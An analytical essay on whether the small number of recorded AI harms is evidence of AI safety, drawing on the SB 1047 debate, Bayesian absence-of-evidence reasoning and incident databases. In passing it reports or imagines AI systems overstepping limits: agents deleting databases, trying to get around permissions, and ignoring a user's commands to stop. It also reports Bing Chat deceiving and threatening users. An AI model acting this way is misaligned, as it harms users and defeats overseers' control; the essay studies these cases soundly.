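# Absence of evidence of AI harm where nobody is monitoring

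## The demand for observed harm and the reply that few are looking

Governments differ over how soon to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and much of the disagreement is about evidence. Opponents of early regulation often point out that few serious AI harms are on record and argue that far-reaching rules should wait for stronger evidence. Supporters have several replies, including the monitoring argument, which is that the small number of recorded harms shows little about safety because few people are in a position to detect and report them.

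Harm, in this dispute, means damage to people, property or institutions, such as the money a pensioner loses to a caller using an AI copy of her grandson's voice. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or took a harmful action that nobody had authorized. For example, it is an incident if a company asks a coding agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to tidy its files and the agent deletes the customer database. If the agent attempts the deletion but a permission setting blocks it, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Monitoring is whatever would lead somebody to notice and record such events, such as an employee reading the agent's activity logs each morning and reporting the attempted deletion.

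A laboratory demonstration belongs in none of these categories. When researchers trick an agent into leaking test data, they show that it can fail in that way, but nobody is harmed. For this reason, *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures compiled by employees of an agent-security vendor, separates realized harm from demonstrated capability.

Nobody in the debate denies that some AI harms have been recorded. The Stanford AI Index, an annual statistical survey, counted 149 documented incidents in 2023 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) follows an international panel of 96 experts in sorting AI risks by the state of the evidence. It lists scams, sexual imagery made without consent, biased or unreliable output and privacy violations as risks with clear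 evidence of harm, and AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of human control over AI systems as risks with unclear but growing evidence. The argument over whether to wait for more evidence is mostly about the second group.

### The demand in its own texts

The best-known statements of the demand come from the fight over California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill to guard against future AI systems that might help cause mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did more than $500 million in damage. According to Brookings, it covered models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, developers of these models would have had to write safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut the models down, and assess risks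 under outside audit. The bill would also have prohibited them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models leading to mass casualties or the creation of weapons, but "ample evidence" of discrimination and misinformation. She also argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that developers had no standardized test to confirm that a system could cause the harms in the bill. She supported the bill's protections for whistleblowers. She also cited a federal report on open models, which anyone can download and run. The report advised the government to monitor these models actively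 and not to restrict them for the time being.

An industry coalition was blunter in NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). It called the harms "entirely theoretical" and said there were no real-world examples of anyone misusing a foundation model (a general-purpose model on which others build applications) to cause a mass casualty event.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a California-only approach might be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". His message only partly supports the demand for observed harm, however. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected largely to the bill's scope, because it selected models by cost and computing power regardless of the setting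 in which people used them. He asked for an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading, which can be done before anyone is harmed. Wiener, in a statement published by the California State Senate, called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a more general form of the demand that December. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Casado (2024) argued that lawmakers should leave the existing rules for computer systems alone until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what those systems already pose. He wrote that discussion of that risk still consisted of research questions and hypotheticals, and went on to conclude that AI "appears to be tremendously safe". The monitoring argument is an objection to this inference from a lack of recorded harm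 to safety. At a conference that Fortune (2024) covered, Casado acknowledged that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias.

The academic version is more conditional. Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers published a joint statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). It held that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", a term it did not define, the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. It also said that scientific understanding was quite limited and that much riskier models were likely in the near future. It called for early-warning systems, reporting of adverse events and continuous monitoring of real-world misuse, which would help show whether the evidence meets that standard.

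In July 2025 the same seventeen, with three co-authors who had worked on the California report, returned to the subject in the journal *Science*. Rishi Bommasani, the lead author, explained the new emphasis in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), saying that policy should help produce evidence faster so that a lack of good evidence does not paralyse governments. The measures he named include more openness from companies about how they reduce risks, outside testing before release with published results, and legal protection for outside testers who act in good faith. He also acknowledged that people had used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation.

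By then the meaning of "evidence" had also widened. In the California report that Newsom had requested around the time of his veto, Bommasani and colleagues counted historical comparison, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. They remarked that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage.

### What speaks for waiting

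People have been wrong about AI dangers before. Many called GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release, but Casado says far more powerful models have since been used for years with minimal effects on the threat landscape. He says the fear that AI-made fake videos would skew the 2024 US presidential election was similarly not borne out. A legislature that had acted on either prediction might have restricted useful technology without preventing any harm.

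Rules also have immediate drawbacks. Lofgren expected that developers liable for other people's misuse would stop releasing open models, on which smaller companies depend. She also expected that lawmakers occupied with hypothetical catastrophes would neglect harms already reaching Californians. A duty to prevent a harm is also hard to meet or enforce when nobody can yet test reliably for that harm. Bommasani and colleagues warned in their 2024 statement that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

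The international expert panel called the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for evidence may leave society unprepared, or make a remedy impossible if capabilities jump.

Most of this case for waiting does not depend on how complete the record of harm is. Compliance would cost the same, and tests of dangerous capabilities would be just as immature, even if every AI incident were recorded. But the appeal to past false alarms does depend on the record. "Minimal effects" can only mean minimal effects that somebody noticed, so the strength of the appeal depends on how hard people were looking.

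### The reply: a biased body of evidence

A common answer to the demand for observed harm is that the world would ideally never have evidence of a catastrophe, since getting it means living through one. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, has made this argument, which would hold even if every AI system were perfectly monitored.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is essential to policy. But they argue that the available evidence is a skewed sample of what there is to know, so a government that acts only on what is already documented will systematically neglect certain problems.

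Casper and colleagues start with selective disclosure. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web. It was usually helpful, but users found that it was sometimes deceptive or aggressive and even threatened them. Nobody was hurt, and a chat program had no direct means of hurting anyone, so the episode was at most something like a near miss. The same behaviour would be more serious in a system able to act on the world. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind it, although other developers could have learned from one. Casper and colleagues see this as part of a wider change. Before 2020 the code and methods behind most leading AI systems were broadly available, but companies have since become more selective about what they release.

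Some harms are also missing from the evidence because they are hard to measure. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make openly hostile statements about a demographic group, and can easily check the result. But models trained this way still associate groups with different words and concepts, and that subtler bias is harder to find. The benchmarks, or standardized tests, that AI research relies on can also fail to measure harm. Casper and colleagues cite a systematic study in which many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly tracked a model's general ability. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 child-related incidents, records are skewed towards acute and legally visible events, while emotional dependence on a chatbot or slow persuasion rarely produces a single event that anyone could report.

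Their third bias favours harms that have a precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and they write that those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. The record of the nine launches was accurate, and better reporting of outcomes would not have changed it, but it was a poor guide to the tenth. Challenger therefore supports a slightly different claim, that a short run of good results is weak evidence about rare disasters, whereas Bing Chat and the hard-to-measure harms bear directly on whether the record is complete.

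Casper and colleagues also describe biases that arise from who does AI research and who funds it. They compare calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and report that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 statement had industry affiliations that the statement did not disclose. This is a reason to check claims from interested parties, including Casado's, but it does not refute them. The California report draws on the same history but says explicitly that it does not attribute the motives of oil and tobacco companies to AI companies.

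Casper and colleagues conclude that ignorance about AI risks is a reason to pass rules that produce information, such as duties to document and report, even where it may justify waiting to restrict what developers can build. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) put their case in plain language for general readers and closed with the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. That saying is too strong, because absence of evidence can be quite good evidence of absence if somebody competent has looked.

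### The monitoring argument, step by step

A more careful version than the slogan has three factual premises and two inferences.

1. **Reporting is patchy.** Incident databases rely on media coverage and so miss events that nobody reports, a limitation noted in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analysed 1,901 incidents. For AI agents in particular, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found no secure, standardized reporting system.
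2. **Outsiders have little access.** An investigator may need proprietary software or a view of a model's internal workings to reconstruct what happened. Many developers also keep activity logs only briefly, or not at all.
3. **Companies withhold findings.** Bing Chat is one case. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice that warns businesses against writing down known dangers, because the documents can later help an opponent in court.
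4. **So serious incidents could occur unrecorded.**
5. **So a thin record is weak evidence of safety.**

The possibility raised in step 4 is much more plausible for some events than for others. An attack that killed thousands would make the news even if AI incidents were poorly reported, though investigators might miss an AI system's role in it. The monitoring argument therefore gives little reason to doubt the coalition's August 2024 statement that misuse of a foundation model had not caused a mass casualty event. It gives better reason to doubt that failed attempts, near misses inside companies and slow harms to individual users are equally rare.

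Laboratory testing cannot fully replace the missing reports either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some failures, such as an agent's reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real-world use.

Step 5 does not imply that AI is dangerous. A road without a speed camera will have no speeding violations on camera, whether or not drivers keep to the limit. Someone who believes that AI systems pose serious risks needs other grounds, such as tests of what the systems can do. Treating the lack of reports as a sign of hidden disasters would be a much worse argument, open to the charge that no observation could count against it. The lack of reports is still weak evidence of safety, and its strength depends on the chance that an incident would have been recorded.

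A sceptic can therefore answer the argument with facts about the first three steps. If the databases catch most serious incidents, if outside researchers can examine the systems that matter, or if companies publish what they find, step 4 loses much of its support, and the lack of recorded harm again counts as evidence that little harm has occurred.

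## When a lack of recorded harm is evidence of safety

The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence comes from Victorian geology. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces it to 1895, when Thomas Sheppard was defending the theory that ice had carried foreign boulders into England. A critic had asked where to find the moraine, the bank of debris that a glacier leaves at its front. Sheppard answered that a missing moraine would not rule out an ice sheet, and he credited the saying to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence when he rejected some geologists' belief that the sea had once covered the land. He argued that so high a sea would have left traces all over the country, and those geologists had found very few.

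Bell's two positions are compatible because geologists can easily miss one bank of debris but could hardly miss the traces of a flooded country. Similarly, a lack of recorded AI harm is stronger evidence of safety the more likely it is that a harm would have been recorded if it had happened.

### Weighing a failed search

The likelihood ratio, the usual tool for such questions, is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the owner of a cabin wonders whether a bear came by overnight, and a passing bear leaves visible tracks in the snow four times out of five. In the morning there are no tracks. The probability of finding no tracks is 0.2 if a bear came and 1 if no bear came, so the likelihood ratio for the hypothesis that a bear came is 0.2.

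The owner multiplies the ratio by her earlier odds of a bear visit. If she thought a visit as likely as not, her odds were 1 to 1, and they fall to 0.2 to 1, a probability of one in six. A ratio of 1 would leave her odds unchanged. The further the ratio falls below 1, the stronger the clean snow is as evidence that no bear came.

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses the bear example, without these numbers, to show when clean snow is no evidence that a bear stayed away. If a friend staying at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, the snow is equally likely to be clean whether or not a bear came, so the ratio is 1. The ratio is also 1 if the owner never looks outside. Similarly, Stephens says that if nobody has looked for a drug's side effects, the lack of known side effects is no evidence that the drug is safe. In the AI dispute, a company that withholds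 what it finds is like the friend, and a company that keeps no activity logs is like the owner who never looks outside.

Stephens considers the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" false when somebody has searched. Donald Rumsfeld, as US defence secretary, invoked it when United Nations inspectors failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. But the inspectors had looked, and they were more likely to find suspicious buildings if the weapons existed than if they did not. Their failure was therefore evidence that the weapons did not exist, though Stephens's argument does not show how strong that evidence was.

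The philosopher Elliott Sober reached a similar verdict in a 2009 paper. Strevens replied to the paper before it appeared in print, in *Objective Evidence and Absence* (2008). The proof starts from the fact that a searcher either finds something or does not, so under either hypothesis the probabilities of these two outcomes add up to 1. If tracks are more likely with a bear than without one, then clean snow must be less likely with a bear than without one. Anyone who would count a discovery as evidence for a hypothesis must therefore count a failed search as evidence against it, however slight. Sober concluded that the saying is literally false, but he read it charitably as a claim that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence.

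Sober's main example was a search for fossils of an animal midway between two living species. Finding one would support the view that the species share an ancestor. Failing to find one counts against that view, but only a little if such an animal would probably have left no fossil that anyone could find.

Strevens disliked a reading on which statisticians' slogan contradicts what they mean by it. He suggested that they mean absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence, where evidence is objective to the extent that investigators agree on the probabilities behind it. If an expedition digs up a fossil of the intermediate form, everyone must accept that the animal existed, because an animal that never lived leaves no fossil. If the expedition finds nothing, investigators can agree that this is evidence against the animal's existence, but not on how strong the evidence is, because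 that depends on how the animal lived, whether its remains fossilized and whether the expedition dug in the right place. They therefore cannot say whether the animal never existed or whether they should have dug for longer.

The dispute over AI harms has the same asymmetry. One well-documented case of an agent deleting a customer database proves that such things happen, however good or bad the monitoring is, while an empty record leaves the question open. Readers who trust the record and readers who doubt it can both accept Sober's proof and still disagree about almost everything that matters for policy, because they assume different chances that a harm would be detected.

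Taken strictly, Strevens's reading would mean that a fruitless search is never scientific evidence that something does not exist unless it covers everywhere. He called this "a rather extreme doctrine" and said that he was interpreting the saying, not defending it. It would be too strong for AI harm, because people can investigate the chance of detection. For example, they can take incidents known from one source and check how many appear in another. The more closely people agree on the chance of detection, the more objective the evidence from a lack of recorded harm becomes.

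Brewer would go further and let scientists treat absence as evidence even when they were unlikely to find anything. His example is the debate over when plate tectonics began. Certain rocks that seem to need moving plates to form are missing from the period between about 1.6 and 1 billion years ago. The geologist Robert Stern infers that the plates were largely still during that time. He argues that evidence of plate movement survives from before and after the gap, so it should have survived from the gap too. Brewer argues that taking the absence seriously led Stern and his opponents to study how such rocks survive, which they might otherwise have neglected.

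This is good advice for research, where researchers can drop a provisional assumption later with few consequences. It is weaker advice for a legislature deciding whether a risk is small enough to leave alone. Stern's check is more useful. If an AI incident database reliably contains minor cases of some harm, its lack of serious cases of the same harm is stronger evidence of safety than it would be otherwise.

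### One possible incident

The strength of an empty record can be calculated. Take one incident that may or may not have happened, such as an agent's deletion of a particular company's customer database last year. Let p be the probability that an observer gives the incident before consulting the record. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that somebody notices the incident, if it happens, and that it enters the record the observer consults. There are three possibilities:

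- The incident happened and is on record, with probability pd.
- The incident happened and is not on record, with probability p(1 − d).
- The incident did not happen, with probability 1 − p.

An empty record rules out the first possibility. The other two have a combined probability of 1 − pd, and the incident happened in only one of them. So the probability that it happened, given no record, is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

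Suppose that half of 1,000 companies had such an incident, so that p is 0.5. If d is 0.9, the record contains 450 of the 500 incidents. That leaves 550 companies with no recorded incident, of which 50, or about 9%, had one. If d is 0.05, the record contains only 25 incidents, and 475 of the 975 companies with no recorded incident, or about 49%, had one. If d is 0, none of the 1,000 companies has a recorded incident and half of them had one, so the observer has learned nothing. These values of d are illustrations, not estimates for AI.

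The likelihood ratio here is simply 1 − d. It is 0.1 with good monitoring and 0.95 with poor monitoring. The final probability also depends on where the observer started:

| Probability before consulting the record (p) | After an empty record, d = 0.05 | After an empty record, d = 0.5 | After an empty record, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.47 |

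If monitoring is poor, an empty record barely changes the estimate of either an optimist who starts with a 0.1 probability of harm or a pessimist who starts at 0.9. Good monitoring that finds nothing lowers the pessimist's estimate to 0.47. A second, independent check of the same quality would lower it to about 0.08 if it also found nothing.

Veterinary scientists use this calculation to decide whether a country is free of an animal disease. *Evaluation of temporal surveillance system sensitivity and freedom from bovine viral diarrhea* applies it to Danish dairy herds and reports the complement, the probability that the disease is absent after surveillance has found no cases. The formula above assumes that nobody records an incident that did not happen, but the version in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* allows for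 such false alarms.

A study of a fox tapeworm in the Nordic countries illustrates how better surveillance can settle a disagreement. *Combining information from surveys of several species to estimate the probability* tests the effect of lowering the starting probability of infection to 0.2. The change raised the calculated probability that Sweden was free of the parasite in 2000 from 0.53 to 0.82, but it made no difference to the result for the end of 2009.

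When the researchers also tried to rule out an infection in 0.05% of foxes instead of 1%, the probability that the country was free of it in 2009 was only 0.54 for Sweden and 0.35 for Norway, but it stayed at 0.98 for Finland. Surveillance that can rule out a common problem may be too weak to rule out a rare one. Similarly, a claim that AI agents "never" delete databases needs much better monitoring than a claim that they seldom do.

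### Many possible incidents

Most people who cite the record are interested in a whole class of harms, not one event. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a medical rule of thumb for surgeons reporting a series of operations without a death or complication. If a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without the complication can therefore set the limit at 1 in 100.

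The 3 in this "rule of three" comes from the chance of seeing no complications. If each patient independently has a probability r of the complication, the chance that all n patients escape it is (1 − r)^n. For small r this is close to e^(−nr), which drops to 0.05 when nr is about 3. Any risk above 3/n would therefore have produced a series with no complications less than one time in twenty. The approximation is meant for more than 30 trials, so the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights are too few for it. The exact calculation gives an upper limit of 28% per flight, so those flights alone did not rule out even a very high risk.

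The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed the complication. When a study reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule can account for thoroughness by including the probability that a complication would be detected.

Suppose customers give a coding agent n tasks, each task has a probability r of causing an incident, and each incident has a probability d of being recorded. Each task then has a probability rd of adding an incident to the record. If the record is empty, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on rd at 95% confidence. The expected number of incidents, nr, is therefore at most 3/d, regardless of the number of tasks. An empty record is compatible with up to about 3.3 expected incidents if d = 0.9, and with up to 60 if d =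 0.05.

These limits apply to the number of incidents expected under the same conditions, and luck may have produced fewer. Limiting the number that actually happened takes a slightly different calculation. The chance that N independent incidents all go unrecorded is (1 − d)^N. At d = 0.05, the largest number with at least a 5% chance of all going unrecorded is 58, close to the simple formula's 60. At d = 0.9 it is one, because two incidents would both go unrecorded only 1% of the time. The simple formula therefore gives a good limit on hidden incidents when monitoring is poor, but its limit is too high when monitoring is good.

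The figure of 60 is an upper limit on the number of hidden incidents at that level of confidence, not an estimate, and the true number may be zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, give a personal example of how confusing the two can mislead. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gave an upper limit for the test's false-alarm rate. Using that limit as the actual rate seemed cautious, but it understated the chance that she had the disorder, giving 1.8% instead of the 5.3% they got from their best estimate of the rate.

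The rule also requires a known number of monitored cases. Drug regulators often lack one, because once a drug is on the market they rely partly on doctors and patients to report side effects voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies not to calculate how common a side effect is from such reports. AI incident databases that rely on media coverage have the same weakness. The total number of chatbot conversations, however large, is the wrong n if nobody checked how most of them turned out.

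The rule's most serious weakness is that it assumes the tasks are independent. Thousands of customers may run copies of the same model, so a flaw that appears for one of them can appear for all of them in the same week. A million clean tasks therefore amount to fewer than a million independent tests. If the tasks were much alike, they may be equivalent to only a handful of independent tests, and n in the rule should be that smaller number.

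Several incidents can also depend on a single chance of detection. If 60 incidents each have an independent 5% chance of entering the record, the chance that none does is less than 5%. But suppose all 60 occur at one company, which has a 5% chance of publishing its logs. Each incident still has a 5% chance of detection, yet the chance of an empty record is now 95%, and it would be the same for 600 incidents, so an empty record no longer rules out 60 or more. Even if the company had a 90% chance of publishing, the record would have a 10% chance of being empty however many incidents had occurred, so an empty record could not be used to set any upper limit at 95% confidence. When a few companies hold most of the information, outsiders cannot make up for unpublished logs by counting more deployments.

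### Harms that are easy and hard to see

No single value of d applies to all AI harms. Strevens breaks the discovery of a fossil into stages in which the animal must have existed, a specimen must have fossilized, and somebody must have found it. Similarly, for an AI incident to be recorded, somebody has to notice the harm, recognize that an AI system was involved, and report it to whoever keeps the record. If each step succeeds half the time, d is only 0.125. The step most likely to fail tends to differ from one harm to another.

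Mass-casualty attacks almost certainly pass the first step. Even if investigators miss an AI system's part in one, the number of AI-assisted attacks can't exceed the total number of attacks. If nobody carried out a mass-casualty biological attack in a given year, nobody carried one out with the help of AI, however poor the reporting of AI incidents was. For this class of harm, d is close to 1, and a lack of recorded attacks is strong evidence that none has happened.

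Near misses inside companies are at the other extreme. When a permission setting stops an agent from deleting a database, no customer loses anything and no journalist hears of it. An engineer who reads the logs may see the attempt at once, so d may be high for the company's internal record and close to zero for a public one. An executive and a member of the public can therefore both reason correctly from a lack of recorded near misses and reach different conclusions. But the executive's confidence is of little use to anyone else until outsiders can check the evidence behind it.

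Slow psychological harm tends to fail at the second step, and sometimes at the first. Suppose a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot every night for a year and gradually stops seeing friends. No single incident occurs, and many teenagers withdraw without using a chatbot. To detect the effect, researchers would have to compare similar users and non-users over time. Collecting more incident reports would not help much, nor would asking users general questions about whether they are happy with the product. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about medicine, where measures of overall quality of life cannot replace a detailed evaluation of a treatment's safety.

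Victims of AI misuse often notice the harm but report it as something else. A pensioner who sends money to a caller with her grandson's voice may tell her bank that she has been defrauded. She may never learn that the voice was synthetic, and the bank may not ask. The fraud is then on record, but not as an AI harm. The value of d is therefore high for fraud records and low for AI incident records, and a person who consults only AI incident databases will miss the case.

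Coverage matters as well as visibility. *Missing data as data* compares a city in which 99% of residents report no burglaries with one in which only 10% do. Both have zero recorded burglaries, but the first zero is much stronger evidence of safety. The second is weaker still if the residents who don't answer differ from those who do. Companies that don't report AI harm may differ in this way from those that do, because a company that has just had an embarrassing failure has more reason to keep quiet than one with nothing to hide.

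When a harm is unlikely to be detected, a lack of recorded cases barely changes an observer's estimate from other evidence, but that is no reason to think the harm is common. A lack of records can never raise the estimate, because the likelihood ratio is 1 − d, where d is the probability of detection, and this is never above 1.

### From past systems to future ones

Even perfect monitoring would only show what has already happened. Opponents of early regulation, like everyone else, also want to know whether future systems will be dangerous, and a past without harm can be very weak evidence about that.

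The limit that a clean record puts on risk depends on what counts as one trial. Suppose general-purpose AI models have been in wide use for four years without a catastrophe. If each year is a trial, the exact version of the rule of three allows an annual risk of up to 53%. If each conversation is a trial, the limit on the risk per trial is tiny, because there have been so many conversations. The per-conversation limit is appropriate if the danger is a random slip that could occur in any conversation. The annual limit is closer to the truth if the danger comes from conditions that change rarely, such as the release of a model with a new ability. Neither limit is a sensible estimate by itself, because people already know something about the risk.

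Winkler and colleagues show how to use experience with an old product when estimating the risk of a new one. A standard contrast agent, which patients receive before a scan, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three alone puts the limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's known risk. Winkler and colleagues instead start from the old agent's risk and allow for the possibility that the new one is several times worse, which gives a limit of 0.11% after the same 167 patients.

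This supports giving AI's record so far some weight, but how much is a judgement about how similar new systems are to old ones. Doctors had used the old contrast agent for a long time, yet in this example Winkler and colleagues gave that experience only as much weight as observing 28 patients on the new one. They could be that confident about the new agent partly because it did the same job as the old one. A chatbot and an AI system that can plan and act for days without supervision are less alike than two contrast agents, so past experience with AI should probably be discounted more.

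Past results also become weaker evidence as conditions change. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* examines how Australia looks for polio by investigating cases of sudden paralysis. Repeatedly finding no polio raises confidence that the country is free of the virus, but only up to a limit, because travellers could bring the virus back at any time and old results gradually become outdated.

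The same reasoning applies to successive AI models. Suppose each new release has a 1% chance of introducing a lasting hidden hazard, and the monitoring that follows each release has a 50% chance of revealing any hazard present. After a long run of clean results, confidence that no hazard is present levels off at about 99%. If monitoring has only a 5% chance, confidence levels off at about 81%, and only better monitoring or safer releases can raise it further, however many more clean results follow.

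For some dangers, the past record is not evidence either way. If earlier systems were unable to carry out a complex cyberattack by themselves, they would have a clean record on such attacks whether or not later systems are dangerous. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it is for the owner who never looks outside. The lack of past catastrophes is stronger evidence of safety once systems have had both the ability and the opportunity to cause one.

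Smaller failures of present systems may be a better guide to later systems. An agent that repeatedly tries to get around its permissions shows a tendency that could matter more in a more capable successor, even if every attempt so far has failed. Many of these failures are near misses inside companies, which are among the events least likely to appear in the public record.

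## How AI incidents are recorded and how many are missed

People who cite the small number of recorded AI harms are relying on incident lists. Two of the best-known public lists are the AI Incident Database (AIID), an open repository launched in 2020, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Both depend mainly on news reports, so the detection probability d for either list is the chance that an incident gets into the news and then onto the list.

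### From event to entry

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into six stages: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Suppose a coding agent deletes a small company's customer database.

Someone has to detect the harm before anyone can record it. That is easy in this example because nobody can look up an order on Monday morning. It would be harder if the agent had changed the delivery address of every fiftieth customer.

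The company then has to attribute the loss to the agent. A missing database looks much the same whether an agent, a colleague or a failing disk caused the loss, and an employee who does not know that the agent was running over the weekend may never suspect it. Even if she does, she needs a record, such as the agent's activity log, that still exists when she looks for it.

Many AI incidents at small businesses probably go unrecorded because nobody discloses them. The owner of a furniture shop, for example, has little reason to tell anyone that she gave an AI system access to her customers' data. If something goes wrong, she can restore a backup and apologize for a technical fault. The incident becomes public only if someone who knows about it posts about it or tells a journalist who thinks it is worth a story.

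If a local newspaper does run the story, in Portuguese, someone still has to submit it to the AIID. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit articles about incidents that they come across in their reading rather than searching systematically, although some use keyword alerts and translation software. One of them would have to find the Porto story, and an editor would then have to accept it as an alleged harm or near harm implicating an AI system.

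The OECD monitor uses software instead of a volunteer. The software takes clusters of articles about the same event from a news platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* explains that the OECD counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly led to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident. If a permission setting had stopped the Porto agent, both lists could in principle have accepted the near miss, but only if it had become public.

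Even when an incident is recorded, the entry may explain very little. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, public incident databases usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's browser history or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. A reader could learn that an agent deleted a database but not whether it had misunderstood a request or followed malicious instructions on a web page.

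Entries can also arrive late. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reviews the 148 incident numbers that the AIID added between May and July 2026 and warns that the delay varies considerably. The batch includes an allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland after a facial recognition match in June 2021, and a patient's stroke in May 2023, allegedly caused by an AI navigation system during sinus surgery. Several notable events involving AI agents in late July 2026 missed the cut-off. A lack of entries about the past few months is therefore weaker evidence that no incidents occurred than a lack of entries about 2023.

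### The latest counts

The AIID's annual count stayed under 100 until 2022. It reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reported that incidents in the first ten months of 2025 had exceeded the total for 2024. These totals are provisional because the AIID keeps adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

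The AIID has continued to add incidents at a faster pace. An earlier roundup by Atherton covers 108 new incident numbers for the three months to January 2026. Judging by the AIID's numbering, another 109 were added from February to April, before the 148 added from May to July. These are the dates when incidents were entered, and many of the events happened earlier.

The OECD's monitor records many more incidents than the AIID. Stanford HAI reports that the OECD count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. Its six-month average was 326 a month, close to the AIID's total for all of 2025. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two lists, the AIID contained 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

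Part of this gap comes from wider coverage, because the OECD's software scans news in many languages without waiting for an editor's review. Another part comes from counting the same event more than once. The software scans news in a rolling four-day window, so it may count an article published a week after the first reports as a separate incident. It also counts what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, such as an article about the general problem of chatbots and teenagers.

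A database search can return far more matches than there are individual cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor and the AIID for cases in the United States in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them. The OECD monitor returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite narratives, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The AIID returned 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six described individual people, three reported safety tests, and three were composite narratives.

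Mengesha and colleagues still consider the databases a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because they expect missing cases to outnumber surplus entries. This is plausible for common harms. But for a rare and widely publicized harm, 85 matches may describe only four cases, so a raw count could easily exceed the true number.

### Which incidents get in

News organizations choose stories for reasons that have little to do with measuring risk. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) argue in *Scheming in the wild* that databases built on news favour incidents that are novel or emotive, that centre on a person, or that cause obvious harm such as a death. Technical misbehaviour that kills nobody is therefore less likely to be recorded. One entry in the AIID's summer batch concerns an agent that reportedly tried to delete a user's emails and ignored her commands to stop. The incident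 presumably attracted coverage partly because the user was Meta's director of AI alignment, whose job is to make AI systems behave as intended. A less prominent user, such as the owner of a furniture company, could lose far more than emails without attracting a reporter.

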